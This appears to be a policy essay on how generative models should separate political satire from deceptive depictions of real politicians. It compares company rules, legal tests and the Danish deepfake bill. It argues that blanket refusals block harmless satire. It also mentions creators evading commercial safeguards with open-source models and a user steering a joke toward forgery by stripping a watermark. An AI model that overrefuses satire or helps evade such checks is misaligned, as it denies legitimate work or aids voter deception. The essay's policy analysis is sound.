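# How generative models should tell political satire apart from deceptive depictions of real people

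## What separates satire from a deceptive depiction

Political satire is invented content that mocks powerful people and institutions. Cartoonists draw presidents as babies, comedians do impressions of prime ministers, and audiences take neither as news. Generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video from a written request, have made satire much easier to produce. Anyone can type a sentence and get a photorealistic picture of a head of government in a clown suit, or change a few words and get one of the same person taking a bribe. Companies that run these models therefore need a rule for requests about real politicians, and the hard part is distinguishing satire that people will recognize as a joke from content they will believe.

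### Four terms and one governor

Take an invented politician, Governor Ruth Alder, who has just cut her state's road-repair budget.

Satire is invented content that criticises or mocks a person, institution or idea, and that its maker intends the audience to recognise as invented. An example is a drawing of Alder cutting the ribbon on a pothole the size of a lake. Parody is satire or humour that imitates a recognisable person, work or style. An example is a script that imitates Alder's weekly radio address, including its folksy sign-off, and has her declare every pothole a state park.

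A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, audio clip or video of a real person. If Alder existed, a lifelike video of her singing opera from the bottom of a pothole would be a deepfake, even though nobody would think she had done it.

A deceptive depiction is synthetic content that a reasonable viewer would take as a record of something a real person said or did, when that person did not say or do it. One example is a muffled phone recording in which Alder's cloned voice promises the repair money to a donor. Another is a fake press release on her letterhead announcing her resignation, which can be made without an image model. The "reasonable viewer" test comes from the law and refers to an ordinary person who sees the whole piece in its context. The claimed event is what such a person would think had happened if the piece deceived them, such as the promise to the donor or the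 resignation. In the opera video, the claimed event is that a sitting governor sang Puccini in a hole in the road. A reasonable viewer would not believe that, so the video is harmless however realistic it looks.

Most public argument uses only the word "deepfake", which does not settle whether anyone is fooled. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual content made by face-swapping, and it still carries that association. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to extract definitions from 826 peer-reviewed papers, and checked by hand the 120 cases where the model's reasoning and its answer disagreed. They found a stated or implied definition in 659 papers, of which 94.7% covered deceptive uses and only 16.7% covered non-deceptive ones (some covered both). A rule against making deepfakes of politicians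 is therefore ambiguous. Taken literally, it bans the opera video, but if "deepfake" is used as most researchers use it, the rule bans deception and leaves unclear whether the opera video is allowed.

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising, had counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to October 11, more than 70% of them without a disclosure. The number of ads and the undisclosed share are both probably too low, because the project's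 search method finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones. For an earlier release from the same count, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and looked for AI visuals themselves. These figures don't measure deceptive depictions, however, because an ad counts as made partly with AI even if it only uses a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage.

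### Realism, hostility and deception come apart

Being realistic, being hostile and being believed are separate properties of a depiction, though people tend to picture the dangerous deepfake as having all three. A rule that uses one of them as a stand-in for another will make predictable mistakes.

The most useful published grouping uses two of the three criteria. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted political deepfakes by whether they were realistic and whether they showed their subject in a good or bad light. They applied this grouping to 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, drawn from an incident database at Purdue University.

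| Type | Realistic? | Tone | Share of the 2024 sample | Example from Wack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | Andrew Cuomo's campaign smearing Zohran Mamdani in the New York mayoral race |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | The same campaign showing Cuomo at work in various city jobs |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | Gavin Newsom's attack on Donald Trump's ballroom renovation |
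| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | The White House showing Trump as a Jedi or as Superman |

The examples come from 2025 and the shares from 2024. Nearly four in five pieces in the sample were unrealistic and not meant to be believed, almost seven times the number of darkfakes. A blanket ban on deepfakes of politicians would therefore mostly affect such pieces. These shares should be read with some caution, because the darkfake share of 11.6% is only about eight of 70 items. The database also includes only known deepfakes, so it misses any that fooled everyone, which lowers the darkfake share by an unknown amount.

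"Realistic" can also describe either the rendering (whether it looks like a photograph) or the scenario (whether it could have happened). Wack and colleagues rely on the scenario. Their foefakes use "obviously fictional scenarios", such as an opponent as Darth Vader, which are still fictional when the image looks photographic. Model developers often mean the rendering when they talk about realism. For deception, the scenario usually matters more. A flawless video of Alder riding a dinosaur through the legislature would fool nobody, while an audio clip of her insulting a voter might fool many people, and bad compression would make it more convincing.

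Hostility is even less useful for telling the two apart. The ribbon-cutting cartoon is meaner to Alder than a realistic picture of her wading through floodwater with a child in her arms, but only the flood picture, a glowfake, could leave voters with a false belief. A filter that looks for attacks on politicians would block the cartoon and allow the glowfake.

A second study, *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar grouping by interviewing people who make this material and people who try to catch it. The researchers spoke to 72 people over 64 hours. The 35 in Taiwan, interviewed around its January 2024 election, were "defenders", the study's term for fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation. The 37 in India, interviewed just after its 2024 election, included both defenders and creators (political consultants, influencers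 and advertisers). Defenders in both places had expected many deceptive fakes of candidates but saw relatively few.

Many AI depictions of candidates, especially in India, were obviously fake. "Soft fakes" flattered a candidate in ways nobody would mistake for footage, such as showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi with religious iconography or putting his face on a dancing rapper. "Deep roasts" mocked candidates just as openly. One put two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about life's failures. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had "purposefully made" one soft fake more cartoony so that viewers would know it was AI, and he thought the message still got through. Creators also had selfish reasons to make the fakery obvious. They worried about defamation charges, and an influencer whose income depends on a known account loses a lot if followers catch him lying.

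Daepp and colleagues reserve "deep fake" for the remaining hostile type, in which the maker hides the use of AI. In their fourth type, "auth fakes", the candidate approves a realistic imitation, such as a speech dubbed into other languages. The use of AI is hidden there, but the politician endorses the words, so hiding the use of AI is also not quite the same as faking a person's conduct.

Daepp and colleagues interviewed mostly experts and elites, and no ordinary viewers. The only creators they interviewed were in India. The study is good evidence that many creators want their work to look invented, but it only weakly supports the claim that audiences always see it that way.

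Some pieces mix the types. Rogelberg reports that in the Texas Senate race, an ad for Ken Paxton showed an AI-made James Talarico taking a crayon to the pages of a Bible and gave him an invented monologue about gender and God. The crayon is a joke, but a viewer could laugh at it and still believe the monologue, which puts words in a real candidate's mouth on subjects that candidates do talk about. Talarico complained that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". Asking whether the whole ad is "satire" doesn't help much, but asking about each claimed event separately at least gives two answerable questions.

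A single rewrite can turn satire into a deceptive depiction. Michigan Public (2026) described an AI video in which Republican candidates and insiders trade puns on the name of Mike Cox, who was running for governor. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's law on AI in campaigns, pointed out that someone could easily have made the same people look very real and say serious, damning things. With the same tools and faces, only the script and the level of realism would differ, and users specify both in their prompts.

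A fake can do harm even when people know it is fake. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI-generated and still absorb its misinformation. The worry is real, but it applies equally to newspaper cartoons, and a rule that tried to stop persuasion by ridicule would have to stop satire.

### What the model has to go on

When a request arrives, the model has the prompt, any uploaded image, the conversation so far and its general knowledge from training. Some products can also look things up. For example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images 2.0 a mode that can search the web while it makes a picture. Searching can help establish whether an event really happened, but not what caption someone will later add to the picture.

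Suppose a user asks for a photograph of Governor Alder asleep at a budget hearing, shot from the press gallery. A comedy account could post it with the caption "Governor unveils bold new fiscal strategy". A page posing as a local newspaper could post it with the date and the name of the committee. The image is identical in both cases, and the prompt quite possibly is too. The model gets no information about which account posted the image, who followed that account, or what happened after someone reposted it without the caption.

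Human fact-checkers rely heavily on that missing context. Daepp and colleagues asked Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, how she knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake. She answered that a real statement of that kind would have caused an outcry in the international press. A generative model can't check for such a reaction because it decides whether to produce a depiction before the public has seen it.

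A user may say "this is for my satire page", which is some evidence of satire, but anyone who wants to deceive can say the same. Requests that point toward deception are stronger evidence. If a user first asks for a joke and then asks the model to remove the visible watermark, add the grain of a security camera and make the setting more believable, the conversation shows that the piece is moving toward deception. Otherwise, the model has to judge the piece mainly by the content of the image or recording, because that is the part most likely to survive resharing.

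### Where a system can stop a request

The "model" users refer to is usually several models run in sequence, and each is a point where the system can decide whether to allow a depiction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document released with the product, describes one such arrangement, though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card for Images 2.6. OpenAI says the political risk is that the new model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people and events.

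A language model first checks the request against company policy and can refuse it before any drawing starts. If the request passes, a second model, a monitor trained to reason about intent and policy, examines all the text and images the user provided. The system analyses an uploaded photo and its prompt together, which matters because an innocent portrait and the words "add handcuffs" are each fine alone but may not be together. The image model then draws the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes a final check by the monitor.

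A company can also act before its model generates anything, by limiting what users can upload. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people. Applying these restrictions doesn't require judging whether something is satire, so they stop satirists as well as forgers.

Each stage of checking has different information. A check on the prompt can identify the claimed event from "asleep at a budget hearing", but it can only predict what the picture will look like. A check on the output can detect whether the picture looks like a wire-service photo or shows Alder in a nightcap with a teddy bear, which would be nearly enough to identify it as satire. A language model in conversation can also suggest adding the nightcap instead of just blocking the request. The fake press release has no picture to inspect, so only the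 language model and any checks the company runs on text can assess it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A rule for telling satire from deception can fail in two ways. The first is wrongly refused satire, where the model declines or spoils a piece that viewers would have recognised as satire. Spoiling counts because the user loses the joke either way, as when someone asks for Alder and her lake-sized pothole and gets a generic woman beside a puddle. The second is missed deception, where the model produces a piece that viewers take as fact.

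Adding more checks lets less deception through but blocks more satire. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of three checks catches 80% of deceptive pieces and wrongly blocks 2% of satirical ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they miss only 0.8% of deceptive pieces (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but they block about 6% of satirical ones (1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). Real checks are not independent. If they apply the same policy, they will tend to misread the same pieces, so the extra checks will catch less deception than independent ones would.

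Missed deceptions are also more visible than wrongly refused satire, because they may end up in the news with the company's name attached, while a refused satirist just gives up. OpenAI's published tests for Images 2.5 use prompts meant to produce violating images, so they measure only the violations that get through. A company that tracks only this kind of error will keep tightening its restrictions.

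Tighter restrictions only partly stop forgers. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they got around the safeguards on commercial models by running open-source ones on their own machines, so refusals do little to stop a well-equipped campaign. They do more to deter casual users. Indian fact-checkers saw the use of one company's voice-cloning software drop off after it introduced a fee of about a dollar a month, apparently because paying tied each clone to an identifiable account. But small obstacles like this deter amateur satirists as well as amateur forgers.

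## Choosing a kind of rule from those AI companies have tried

The rules that AI companies have tried differ mostly in how much the model has to work out. To refuse every named politician, it only has to recognise a name. With an opt-out list, it must also check whether the person is on the list, and with a consent rule, whether the person has given permission. A rule against deception is much harder to apply because the model has to predict what strangers will believe. A company can also leave that judgment to the user and the courts. Most companies combine these approaches, sometimes within one product, and some combinations give odd results.

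Companies also write rules both in usage policies, which cover what customers may do with a product, and in instructions to the model, which cover what it makes. Once someone has posted the picture of Governor Alder asleep at a budget hearing as news, the company can still enforce its usage policy by closing the customer's account, but its instructions to the model no longer help.

### Refusing every named politician

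A flat refusal is easy to apply and predictable, and users can't get around it by saying they run a satire page. It also prevents pictures from circulating without their captions, because the model never makes them. The case for refusal is strongest in the last weeks before an election, when a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn could do damage that nobody can repair before the vote. Anyone who wants a cartoon of the candidate can still draw one by hand.

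Midjourney, an image generator, did roughly this in March 2024, when it blocked prompts for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before that year's presidential election. Its terms also barred customers from making images for political campaigns or to influence an election, whether or not the images would fool anyone.

Satire of a politician has to identify the politician, so a flat refusal blocks nearly all of it, including the unrealistic pieces that made up most of Wack and colleagues' 2024 sample.

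Anthropic applies a version of this rule to writing. It publishes the system prompts, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation, that it uses on Claude's website and phone apps. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, Claude may write creatively about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". Claude is also meant to avoid persuasive content that attributes invented quotes to real public figures. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and these prompts change between models, so the current wording may differ.

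The sentence is about creative writing, though the quoted words alone would also rule out a biography. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic lets Claude discuss virtually any topic factually, so Claude may write an essay on Alder's road budget. The rule does prohibit the parody of her weekly radio address in which every pothole becomes a state park.

Anthropic's usage policy would allow that parody, because the policy bans political content designed to mislead voters and no voter would believe the claim about new state parks. But the fake press release announcing Alder's resignation violates both the policy and the prompt. The instruction to the model is therefore stricter on written satire than the rule for customers, and a user who has read only the usage policy will be surprised when the model refuses the parody.

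It is less clear how strict the instruction is in practice. Anthropic wrote "avoids" here but "NEVER" in the child-safety rules in the same prompt, so this seems to be a default that allows exceptions. But the sentence includes no reason, so it is hard to know when Claude should make an exception.

The half about invented quotes is easier to defend, because people who copy and paste a made-up line from Alder often leave out the comic setting around it. If the radio parody contains one dull, plausible sentence about cancelling bridge inspections, somebody can lift that sentence out and nothing will mark it as a joke. That risk justifies being careful with plausible quotes in persuasive writing, but it's a poor reason to avoid the state parks.

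The prompt has a separate rule for pictures that Claude draws with code, which happens to affect political cartoons. It tells Claude to refuse to draw any known fictional character, and to judge a request by what the finished picture would show, even if the user leaves out the character's name. Claude would have to refuse to draw the White House's picture of Trump as Superman, or an opponent as Darth Vader, because Superman and Vader are fictional characters. The prompt's sentence about public figures doesn't mention disguises, so it is unclear what Claude should do with a story about "Governor Ruth Elder", who has cut a road budget and has a folksy sign-off, like the governor she is based on. Satirists have used such thin disguises for centuries, usually to avoid censorship.

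### Letting politicians opt out

When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it also loosened its policy on which image requests to refuse. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. The model could now depict public figures unless they asked OpenAI to put them on an opt-out list.

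In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) wrote that OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone and did not want to judge who was "important enough" for special treatment. She also argued that employees of AI labs shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses the employees never imagined.

Two of Jang's arguments apply directly to satire. She said that she and her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt others. She thought the question was flawed because it made people justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. She also thought companies rarely count what is lost through inaction, meaning all the jokes and ideas that never appear because a company feared the worst. This includes satire that people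 abandon after a model refuses to help, and Jang deserves credit for counting a loss that hardly anyone will complain about.

But none of this shows that an opt-out list is the right tool. Jang acknowledged that public figures are tricky because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlap. An opt-out list doesn't separate them, and it lets the person with the strongest interest in the outcome decide. Newspapers don't give governors that choice over whether a cartoonist may draw them.

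If Alder opts out, users can't make the picture of her taking a bribe or the ribbon-cutting cartoon. If she stays in, they can make the cartoon, but the list doesn't stop them from making the bribe picture. Her choice has no bearing on whether a given picture would fool anybody, so any protection against deception has to come from another rule.

The list also depends on politicians knowing about it. A president's lawyers will find the form, but a candidate for county commissioner may never hear of it, and reporters probably scrutinize a fake about her less than one about the president.

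Four months later, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered an opt-out form to "public figures" who did not want the model to depict them. Jang had described opting out as open to anyone the models could depict, and one reader had asked under her post what would happen to "normal" people. The form brings back the category she had hoped to do without, since someone at OpenAI presumably has to decide whether an applicant is a public figure.

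An opt-out list is easier to justify for people who never sought office. A singer who appears in thousands of humiliating pictures can reasonably ask for them to stop, and the public loses little political criticism if they do. Unlike a flat refusal, the list also allows satire of anyone who hasn't objected, which probably includes most politicians.

### Requiring the depicted person's consent

In the same July 2025 guidance, OpenAI sets a much stricter rule for uploads, forbidding users to edit an image or video of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user can get a picture of Alder in a paper crown by typing a request, unless she has opted out, but needs her permission to add the same crown to an uploaded press photo of her, even if the two pictures look alike.

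The distinction makes sense for private people. A model can't draw somebody's former girlfriend from her name, so a person who wants to humiliate her has to upload a photo, which a consent rule can block. But when the subject is a governor, the rule forbids photomontage, an old and respectable way of attacking the powerful. It would have forbidden John Heartfield's photomontages of Hitler in the 1930s.

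A consent rule for all depictions of politicians would have the worse problem of favouring flattery. Alder's campaign would approve the flood picture and reject the lake-sized pothole, so the rule would make the same mistake as a filter that looks for attacks. Consent works well for imitations like the dubbed speeches that Daepp and colleagues found in India, where the politician endorses the words, but it doesn't establish that a depicted event happened.

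OpenAI is stricter still about voices. The October 27 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, limits the assistant to preset voices (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant may change tone, pace and vocabulary within the range of a human speaker, but it may not clone anyone's voice, and users can't override the rule. ChatGPT could write the parody of Alder's radio address and read it aloud in a stock voice, but it could not do an impression of her, even with her consent.

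Impressionists lose something here, but that is easier to accept than losing cartoons. Audio can't signal satire with a pen-and-ink line or a lake-sized pothole, so only the words can reveal the joke, and a short clip may leave out the funny ones.

### Forbidding deceptive or harmful uses

A rule against deception targets the harm itself, so in principle it allows a hostile cartoon but blocks a flattering forgery. Several companies include such a rule in their usage policies. OpenAI bars customers from using its image and video tools to defraud, scam or mislead others, and it counts attempts to hide the use of AI as misleading. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes where the purpose was to deceive, but it let Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic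 work.

OpenAI's safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.5 shows that the company still lists political deepfakes as a danger, even as it has loosened other restrictions. OpenAI (2026) also listed deepfakes and content provenance among the priorities in its June public policy agenda.

The main drawback of a deception rule is that the model is badly placed to apply it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation and rarely knows the user's intent or what will happen to the output. OpenAI responds by writing more specific guidance, so that similar prompts get similar results. The Model Spec itself says that many breaches of OpenAI's usage policies concern what people do with content after the model has generated it, and that the company deals with those mainly outside the model.

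That division of labour is reasonable for spam, but it works less well for a fake resignation the night before an election, because the picture is already circulating by the time a company closes the account. So a deception rule in a usage policy isn't enough. The model also needs a version it can check against the request and the draft picture, such as "Don't make a realistic recording of a candidate announcing a withdrawal that hasn't happened", because "Don't deceive voters" is too vague.

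Rules against harm are harder to write without also banning satire. In its guidance on real people, OpenAI forbids images made to "impersonate, harass, intimidate, or otherwise harm" the person depicted. Parody imitates people, and satire is often meant to harm a reputation. Alder would sincerely say that the ribbon-cutting cartoon had harmed her, especially if she lost votes because of it. If "harm" includes embarrassment, the rule bans political cartoons. A usable version has to name the harms it covers, such as sexual images, threats or false accusations that people will believe.

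Some companies have dealt with this by adding exceptions. Google's exception covered artistic work. In January 2020, Facebook, now Meta, announced a ban on deceptive deepfake videos that explicitly exempted parody and satire. This exemption was easier to apply because the ban governed what people posted, and a moderator can see a post's caption and the account behind it.

An exception for satire does little in a rule that covers only deception, because a joke that viewers recognise hasn't deceived them. It matters much more in a rule against harm or impersonation, which the joke would otherwise break. But people can also use the exception as an excuse. The makers of the ad with James Talarico's invented monologue could point to the crayon and claim that the exception covers the whole ad. An exception should therefore depend on whether viewers will recognise each invented event as invented,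 regardless of what the maker calls the piece.

### OpenAI's separate rule about political audiences

The best-known political provision in OpenAI's Model Spec is about persuasion, though people can easily mistake it for a rule about deepfakes. It forbids models to produce content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. It has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it. Models may produce political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

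In the examples, the model should write a persuasive speech for "Candidate X". It should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts that uses the economic anxieties of 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain to stir anti-government feeling. In both of these cases it can offer a version for a general audience. OpenAI notes in the same place that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning, so Candidate X's campaign manager shouldn't request the speech, even though the model should write it.

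This provision doesn't distinguish satire from deception. A forged resignation letter addressed to the whole state is untargeted, so other rules have to stop it. A truthful, funny piece written to play on the fears of young drivers with ruined car suspensions might count as targeted manipulation. Both results are defensible if the concern is manipulation, but a developer who relied on this provision to prevent fake depictions of politicians would miss most of them.

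The Spec also permits some roasts. By default the assistant shouldn't engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals, but that default has only "user" authority, so a user can override it by explicitly asking. In the Spec's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and refusing would be a violation. Alder hasn't asked to be roasted, so the example doesn't settle her case. But the default covers "individuals" in general, which suggests that a user may request a roast of her too. The separate ban on hateful content has root authority, so the assistant may joke about her road budget but not demean her religion.

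In its rules on illicit behaviour, OpenAI has the model normally assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and otherwise allowed, and forbids it from asking about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse. If the same approach governed political depictions, ChatGPT could not ask "Is this satire?" about the budget-hearing photo and act on the reply, though the reply would be of little use because a forger would also say yes.

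OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update dealt with teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities. OpenAI did not describe either update as changing the treatment of political content. The third revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), was larger and reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

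The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the highest-level principles unchanged, the order of authority fundamentally the same, and the document as a whole similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 provisions are therefore a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though quotations of the current text should come from the October 2026 edition.

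Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case, although OpenAI says it aims to choose difficult prompts near an important boundary. Alder on a dinosaur and Alder's forged resignation would be too easy in the same way as examples for a satire rule. The photo of her asleep at the hearing is a better example, because people who agree on the principle could still disagree about the picture.

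### Leaving it to the user and the law

One respectable argument for the most permissive kind of rule is that courts see the published piece with its caption, its author and the people who believed it, which is context a model lacks. Courts also have long experience with politicians who claim that a joke was a lie. Jang's view that lab employees shouldn't decide what people create supports a more permissive rule, although OpenAI has never adopted the most permissive kind.

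xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, came closer. In its acceptable use policy of January 2025, it left users free to use the service as they saw fit, provided they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected the company's guardrails. Even there the guardrails are a reservation, so the company kept the power to refuse. Grok's image generator had already shown the attraction and the risk of a light touch in August 2024, when users filled the social network X with pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris in scenes that other companies' generators refused to draw.

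Legal remedies usually come late. Alder could sue over the fake phone call about the repair money and win two years after losing the election. The law also works best against people a plaintiff can find. The Indian creators who told Daepp and colleagues that they worried about defamation charges had names, accounts and incomes to lose. An anonymous forger has less to fear, so the law may deter satirists more than forgers.

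Laws also vary from place to place. OpenAI has its models follow applicable law, including local law where it deploys them locally, and tell users what kind of material they left out for legal reasons and why. That disclosure helps, but users still don't get the satire. In a country where insulting the president is a crime, a company that defers to the law ends up singling out the most powerful politician for protection from satire.

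### What each rule does to a plain editorial cartoon

A useful way to check any of these rules is to apply it to a request that should be easy. Suppose a user asks for a black-and-white cartoon of a real politician, here called Governor Alder, cutting the ribbon on a pothole the size of a lake, with her name on her sash. The cartoon is hostile and identifies her, but nobody could take it as a record of an event.

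| Kind of rule | What happens to the cartoon | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all named politicians | The model declines or draws an anonymous governor | The target of the joke |
| Allow unless the person opts out | The model draws it unless Alder is on the list | Satire of the politicians who most dislike it |
| Require consent | The model draws it only if Alder agrees | Nearly all criticism |
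| Forbid deceptive or harmful uses | The model draws it, unless "harm" includes ridicule | Nothing under a deception rule; possibly the cartoon under a loose harm rule |
| Leave it to the user and the law | The model draws it where the law allows | Nothing in most democracies, but forgeries get through too |

Offering a substitute doesn't make the first rule work for satire. When a parent asks for a birthday banner with a famous blue hedgehog, Anthropic has Claude offer an original skateboarding axolotl instead, which may well delight the child. But a picture of an invented governor at a pothole is no use to someone who wants to criticise Ruth Alder.

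The first three rules can block the cartoon without reducing deception, because the cartoon posed no risk of deceiving anyone. That is a strong reason to build the main rule around deception and to keep flat prohibitions for narrow cases, such as cloned voices, where there are few ways to signal a joke. Opt-outs and consent requirements can still protect private people and performers, but they would let a governor veto satire of his or her conduct in office.

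## Deciding who is depicted and how much protection they keep

Governor Alder shouldn't be able to block a cartoon about her road budget, but her twelve-year-old son or the woman next door could reasonably object to appearing in one. A rule against deception alone would treat them all the same, because a cartoon of the neighbour stuck in a pothole wouldn't deceive anyone either. The model therefore has to consider who the person is as well as what viewers will believe. American courts have made similar distinctions between people for decades, mostly to decide who can win a libel suit. A model can use many of the courts' categories, but not the legal test that goes with them.

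### Public officials, public figures and everyone else

In March 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement appealing for money to defend Martin Luther King Jr. Some of its statements about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, were false. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel although the ad didn't name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964).

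Since then, a public official who sues over a defamatory falsehood about official conduct has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the test does not depend on spite. A columnist who invents a bribe can be liable even if they like Alder, and hating her would not make them liable for an honest mistake.

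The U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule in 1967 to public figures outside government, and explained who they are in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for a family suing the policeman who had shot their son. The magazine of the ultraconservative John Birch Society called him a "Communist-fronter". A 5–4 majority found that Gertz was a private person and didn't have to prove actual malice. States could let people like him win by showing carelessness.

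*Gertz* treats public officials as a separate category and classifies other people by how they came to public attention. All-purpose public figures have so much fame or influence that they count as public in every context. Limited-purpose public figures have "thrust themselves to the forefront" of a particular controversy and count as public only for that controversy. Everyone else is private. The Court said that someone might become a public figure involuntarily, but that such cases must be "exceedingly rare".

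A model can't apply the actual malice test itself, because the test depends on what a speaker knew at the time of publication, which a court works out later from drafts, emails and testimony. It may also be unclear whose knowledge counts when one person writes the prompt, a model draws the picture and a stranger reposts it. Courts protect satire because a joke that nobody could take as fact isn't a false statement of fact, which is how Hustler magazine beat the preacher Jerry Falwell in 1988. Without that rule, a literal reading of the test would condemn every satirist, since anyone who draws Alder beside a lake-sized pothole knows that no such pothole exists.

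The classes are more useful because they indicate whom the public may ridicule without permission, and on what subjects. If a pastor leads the campaign against Alder's budget, satirists may mock his speeches about roads but not his marriage. The classes shouldn't loosen the rule on forgery, though. A fake resignation by Alder would do far more damage than one by her neighbour, so a company that relaxes all its restrictions for "public figures" weakens protection against forgery where it is more needed.

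### The separate interest in a face and a voice

Libel law protects reputation. Many American states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice even when nobody has said anything false about them. That right can conflict with free speech, and California's courts have a test for resolving the conflict.

The artist Gary Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawings on lithographs and T-shirts. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court considered whether he had added enough creative material to make his work more than "a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". It decided he hadn't, because he had put his skill into getting the faces right. Two years later, the court applied this transformative-use test in *Winter v. DC Comics*, where the musicians Johnny and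 Edgar Winter objected to a comic book that had turned them into half-worm villains. The court ruled for DC Comics because the half-worm characters were transformative.

Alder's ribbon-cutting cartoon would easily pass the test. A plain portrait of her on a mug might fail even though it would mislead no voter, and a deadpan impression might fail because its humour depends on accuracy. The cloned phone call in which she promises repair money to a donor is harder to classify, since it imitates her voice exactly but adds an invented scene that its maker could argue is creative. The test is therefore a poor way to detect deception. A model can still treat heavy transformation as a good sign, because exaggerations such as worms and lake-sized potholes usually make the invention visible.

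Denmark has proposed a much broader right. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, notified to the EU in 2025, would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death and cover foreigners too. The act would mainly give people a legal basis for demanding that platforms take imitations down. Drawing a cartoon would remain lawful because a cartoon isn't realistic, and generating a realistic picture without publishing it wouldn't breach this provision either.

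The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's notes list reputation among those interests. Satirists often aim to damage a reputation, so whether their work stays exempt depends largely on what counts as "misinformation". The Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law doesn't clearly define the term, and a member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*.

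Cyprus enacted a close copy in March 2026, with a similar exception and limit. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* points out that a satirical deepfake of a minister could count as disinformation because it shows something untrue, or as protected criticism because the untruth is the joke. The commentary proposes that satire should lose its protection only when it is materially misleading and the risk is serious and concrete, with an especially high threshold for political criticism. A model could apply that test much more easily than the statute's own wording. French criminal law is already closer to a rule a model could use. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), it covers AI-made images or words of a person, shared without consent, when it is neither obvious nor stated that they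 are artificial.

The Danish draft was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, only introduced the bill on October 8. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the bill kept both the satire exception and the misinformation limit. Parliament still had to approve it, and Stampe hoped it would be in force around the new year.

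In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe conceded that the line around satire would be hard to draw and said the courts would have to draw it. Somebody had turned a photo from her profile into a video of her speaking, and she found that intrusive even if the video carried the word "satire" at the end. Her reaction is understandable, but blocking depictions of a serving minister because they are intrusive would also block many ordinary impressions. She also worried that viewers might think the video was really her, which is a better reason for a model to refuse.

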